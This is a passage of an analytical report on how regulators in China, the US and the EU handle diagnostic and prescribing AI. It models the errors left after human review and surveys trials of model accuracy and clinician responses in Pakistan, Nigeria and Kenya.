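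All three systems depart from these patterns. The NMPA measures the performance of registered devices much as the FDA does, by sensitivity and specificity for specified types of patients and scanners. China therefore treats errors as a rate when software reads images, and relies on the doctor mainly when a model generates text. The NMPA has probably never registered a text-generating model for diagnosis.

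The FDA's exemption for decision support is close to the Chinese approach because it relies on a professional to check each recommendation. Utah's pilots combine the two ideas, since doctors review every case at first and only a sample later.

The EU requires makers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, which assumes that error can be measured. It also lets a hospital build its own device without outside certification, so the same institution can make the device and oversee it.

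### Errors left after review

Each system relies on human review somewhere, but review can add errors as well as remove them. Three quantities determine the result:

- e is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong
- d is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer catches and corrects
- f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils

**errors left after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f**

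The term e(1 − d) represents model errors that the reviewer misses, and (1 − e)f represents good drafts that the reviewer makes worse, for example by deleting a drug the patient needs.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model drafts prescriptions and gets 5% of them wrong. The doctor catches 80% of the errors and spoils 1% of the correct drafts:

- 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0100 + 0.0095 = 0.0195

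About 2% of cases end wrong, and the doctor caused nearly half of them.

Whether this is good depends on how doctors do without the model. If doctors working alone err in 4% of cases, reviewing the model's drafts is better only when:

- 0.05(1 − d) + 0.0095 < 0.04, which means d > 39%

A doctor who catches half the errors would easily beat that, but with one who approves nearly everything, patients would be safer if the hospital switched the model off.

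If the model improves until only 1% of its drafts are wrong, but the doctor still introduces errors into 1% of the correct ones, review removes errors from 0.01 × d of all drafts, where d is the share of errors the doctor corrects, and adds them to 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Review then reduces errors only when d exceeds 99%. With d at 80%, the error rate would rise from 1% to about 1.2%. A permanent duty to review every case could therefore start to harm patients as models improve.

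That result depends heavily on f. If the doctor spoiled only one correct draft in 1,000, review would be worthwhile whenever d exceeded about 10%. A good reviewer of an accurate model should therefore change very little, and an inspector who saw few changes could not tell that reviewer from one who never reads the drafts. Chinese rules do not require hospitals to keep each draft with the final prescription, but a hospital that did so could estimate d and f by having experts judge a sample.

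The formula counts all errors equally, which is a serious limitation. A doctor who delays ten routine refills but stops one dangerous dose has made more errors than they prevented, yet most people would still want that doctor to review the prescriptions.

It also covers only one reviewer, and adding another may help less than expected. Suppose a doctor and then a pharmacist each catch 80% of the errors in the first example. If they miss different kinds of error, 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.2% of cases still contain a model error. If the pharmacist misses exactly what the doctor missed, the figure stays at 1%. That could easily happen with last year's high potassium result.

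Finally, the formula has no term for accountability. Someone could accept that review adds a few errors and still prefer it because a named doctor answers for the result. This is probably the best defence of the Chinese rules if models become very accurate, but it differs from the argument that review makes patients safer.

### How often models are wrong

The most striking recent results come from Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announces the study.

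An earlier paper on the system, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes the test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step encounters. The doctor or AI being tested decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. Another language model, the "Gatekeeper", has the case file and reveals information when asked.

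In the 2026 study, MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the hard cases. Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

The study used only simulated cases and did not test treatment or follow patients' health. The doctors worked individually, whereas a real hospital could send a very hard case to specialists. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors'. The company has not given a start date.

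These results raise doubts about any system that relies on review. A model that is wrong in one emergency case out of five needs checking, but the doctors who would check it got more than half of those cases wrong on their own. Recognising a bad diagnosis may be easier than finding the right one, so the doctors could still be useful reviewers. The Microsoft scores don't show whether they would be, because the doctors never saw the system's answers.

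Other comparisons had similar results. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, lists eight from 2024 to 2026. In all eight, the model alone outscored the doctors. Most of the comparisons used written cases or actors playing patients.

One of the eight, by Brodeur and colleagues, included 76 real emergency cases. OpenAI's o1 model gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 67.1% of them, compared with 55.3% for doctors. The model received only text, and the researchers did not test doctors working with it. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs whose symptoms returned. The medical team suspected the medicine was failing. The model cited a history of lupus in the record and correctly suggested that the disease had inflamed the heart.

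Good diagnosis does not guarantee good decisions afterwards. In another of the eight comparisons, by Ferber and colleagues, models worked through the records of 574 past emergency patients. The models diagnosed 87.8% correctly but requested only 53.5% of the relevant procedures. Doctors did worse on both measures, at 78.1% and 38.3%.

Liévin and colleagues come closer to testing prescribing. Actors played patients over several visits, and the task involved clinical guidelines and lists of available drugs. Reviewers rated 95% of the Google model's plans for the first visit as appropriate, compared with 72% of the doctors' plans. The doctors had to use text chat, which they were not used to, and nobody had to search through a long medical record. Judging a plan appropriate is also broader than judging a prescription correct.

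The NOHARM benchmark (Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures potential harm directly, using 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor consulted a specialist. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions as helpful or harmful, and the researchers compared the recommendations of 31 models with those ratings. They counted harmful omissions as well as harmful actions. Recommendations had the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, depending on the model.

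That figure covers treatment decisions in general and is not a medication-error rate. It is also the worst result among models from 2025, so applying it to the best models of late 2026 would be unfair. Safety scores correlated only moderately with scores on existing AI and medical-knowledge tests, and this finding may last longer. To learn how often a model could harm someone, the FDA has to measure that directly. This supports its proposal to test abilities such as gathering information separately from clinical knowledge.

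### What reviewers do with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan of whether doctors would notice errors planted in a model's advice. It ran from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered critical evaluation of a model's output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half got sound recommendations, while the rest got recommendations with a deliberate error in three of the six cases.

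The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted the model.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because half of the cases in the flawed group had sound advice. If the planted errors did not worsen doctors' choices in the cases with sound advice, doctors made the right first choice in roughly 54% to 62% of the cases with an error. The lower figure uses the trial's adjusted difference between the groups, and the higher one uses the raw percentages. Doctors therefore probably got around four in ten of the cases with an error wrong, compared with about one in ten for doctors with sound advice.

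The trial raises concerns about the EU's approach, because these doctors had more preparation than a hospital is likely to give its staff and knew that models make mistakes. However, the trial covered only diagnosis, and the doctors worked from written cases without the pressure of a waiting room. The error rate of one case in two was also much higher than any hospital would tolerate. Rarer errors might be harder to notice, because doctors who usually get good advice have less reason to check it.

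Doctors can also lose accuracy by rejecting correct advice. Three of the comparisons in the Nature Medicine comment tested doctors alone, doctors with a model's help, and the model alone. Goh and colleagues ran two of them, and McDuff and colleagues ran the third.

| Study | Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, 2024 | Diagnosis, 6 cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
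| Goh, 2025 | Treatment and other management, 5 cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff, 2025 | Diagnosis, 302 hard cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

Doctors using the model did not score highest in any of the three studies, as they should have if they had corrected its mistakes and kept its good answers. They may have dismissed correct answers, or asked the model less useful questions than the researchers did. In the management study, which is the most relevant to prescribing, doctors using the model did about as well as the model alone and clearly better than doctors without it. All three studies tested models that are now several generations old.

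### Prescribing in two Nigerian clinics

The most detailed evidence on how people handle a model's advice about drugs comes from Kano, Nigeria. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports on 660 patient visits at two clinics there in early 2025. Community health workers, who have a three-year diploma, examined each patient and wrote a plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker then revised the plan or kept it unchanged.

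A doctor examined the same patient afterwards and provided the treatment, so the model's advice could not hurt anyone. The doctor later judged both versions of the worker's plan without knowing which came after the model's comments. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and urinary infection, which gave them evidence that did not depend on anyone's opinion.

The health workers changed their prescriptions in 54% of plans. They reported after 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care. But the doctors found an incorrect or unnecessary medicine in about 21% of plans both before and after the model's comments. The share of plans that lacked a needed medicine fell 2.5 percentage points, from 38.3%. The laboratory tests showed no significant improvement in matching treatment to disease.

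Abaluck and colleagues also used GPT-5 to label each of the model's recommendations according to whether it would bring the worker's plan closer to the doctor's. For prescriptions, the workers followed about 52% of the recommendations that would bring it closer and 35% of those that would take it further away. This gives a rare chance to put measured numbers into the formula. Leaving out recommendations with no clear direction, about 47% were bad (e), the workers rejected 65% of the bad ones (d), and they also rejected 48% of the good ones (f):

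- 0.47 × 0.35 + 0.53 × 0.48 ≈ 0.42

If the workers had accepted every recommendation, they would have been wrong 47% of the time. Their review reduced this to about 42%, counting a rejected good recommendation as an error, so they could tell good advice from bad, but only a little.

Some of the workers' mistakes had nothing to do with judging the advice. In one case, the model's advice was to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug, and by luck the patient did have malaria.

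These numbers do not apply directly to a Chinese hospital. A doctor should be better than a community health worker at spotting a bad recommendation, and a newer model should make fewer of them. The doctor's plan, used as the standard, was presumably sometimes wrong too. The result may be more relevant to a village clinic, where the person who reviews the software's recommendations has less training and works without a pharmacist.

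The workers' incomplete notes explained only part of the poor advice. When the researchers gave the model the doctor's own description of the patient's symptoms and examination, together with the worker's plan, its suggestions about laboratory tests improved. But it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the doctor's.

#### When the judges disagree

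The Kano study also shows how much an error rate can depend on who judges. Academic doctors reviewed the notes for 59 patients, selected because the treating doctor saw a large potential loss of health or a large difference between the two plans. Judging from the notes, the reviewers found that the share of plans with any error was about 16 percentage points lower with the model's help. The doctors who had examined the same patients found no significant improvement.

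Much of the disagreement seems to have involved patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to do more about it, which the academic reviewers valued more than the treating doctors did. The academics may have known more about the long-term risks, while the treating doctors may have known that a patient had come about something else or was unlikely to keep taking the tablets.

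In the blood-pressure case, a proposal to add valsartan could therefore look excellent to a reviewer who reads the transcript but less sensible to a doctor who has spoken to the patient. This also complicates the FDA's plan to compare devices with a panel of clinicians, because a panel that reads text might approve a product that doctors in the clinic would rate as no improvement. The FDA could reduce this risk by requiring some judges to see the patients, but testing would then be slower and much more expensive.

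### When the model checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, clinicians make the decisions first, and a model then checks them for mistakes. This resembles software that flags a doctor's dose, which Chinese rules clearly allow.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called AI Consult. Whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, AI Consult sends the record so far to the model. A green mark means that the model found no problem. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. The clinician must read and acknowledge a red alert before continuing.

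Penda arrived at this design partly by trial and error. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button for feedback, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda then considered checking the plan when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable taking it back. Too many red alerts also made clinicians likely to ignore them, so Penda relaxed the threshold for missing details in the patient's history.

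Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors who reviewed records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. For treatment, that is about seven fewer visits with an error in every 100. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

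Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which supplied the model. The error counts may also overstate the improvement in care, because the reviewers judged written records and the tool prompts clinicians to write better ones.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested the tool more rigorously. They randomly assigned 103 Penda clinicians to work with or without it and analysed the results for 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. But after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool. The plausible range was from 13 fewer to one more, so the tool may have had no effect.

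Expert reviewers in the trial were more likely to find that clinicians with the tool had recorded an appropriate treatment plan. But the researchers found no clear difference in whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly, prescribed malaria drugs without a positive test, or started treatment for newly diagnosed high blood pressure, though the groups for some of these comparisons were small. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model.

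The main weakness was apparently how clinicians responded to the model's red alerts. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and judged 91.8% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and only 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

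Clinicians fully followed only 195 of the 1,000 alerts, so at least 521 of the 716 unjustified choices involved ignoring some or all of the advice. Blind trust therefore cannot explain most of those choices. In Pakistan, nearly the opposite happened, and doctors followed too much bad advice. The settings were very different. Penda clinicians had already made a decision and had a patient waiting when the alert appeared, while the doctors in Pakistan were looking for an answer.

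A regulator who worries only about automation bias would miss the problem of doctors ignoring good warnings. A hospital that trained its doctors to be suspicious of software might make them ignore more of these warnings. Designers could instead show the evidence for an alert when the doctor is deciding, which would give the doctor less reason to trust it blindly or dismiss it. Penda's experience suggests that timing matters, though neither study compared different displays.

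Both Penda studies used GPT-4o. A newer model would probably give better advice, but that might not help much if clinicians kept ignoring it. Better advice could also make clinicians more willing to rely on the tool, which would help in most cases and hurt in the few where the tool was wrong.

The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool. This is reassuring about common harms but is weak evidence about rare ones. Simulations based on the trial's results indicated that researchers would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events. Harm from valsartan in a pregnancy that nobody asked about is probably rare enough that a trial of 9,000 patients could miss it.
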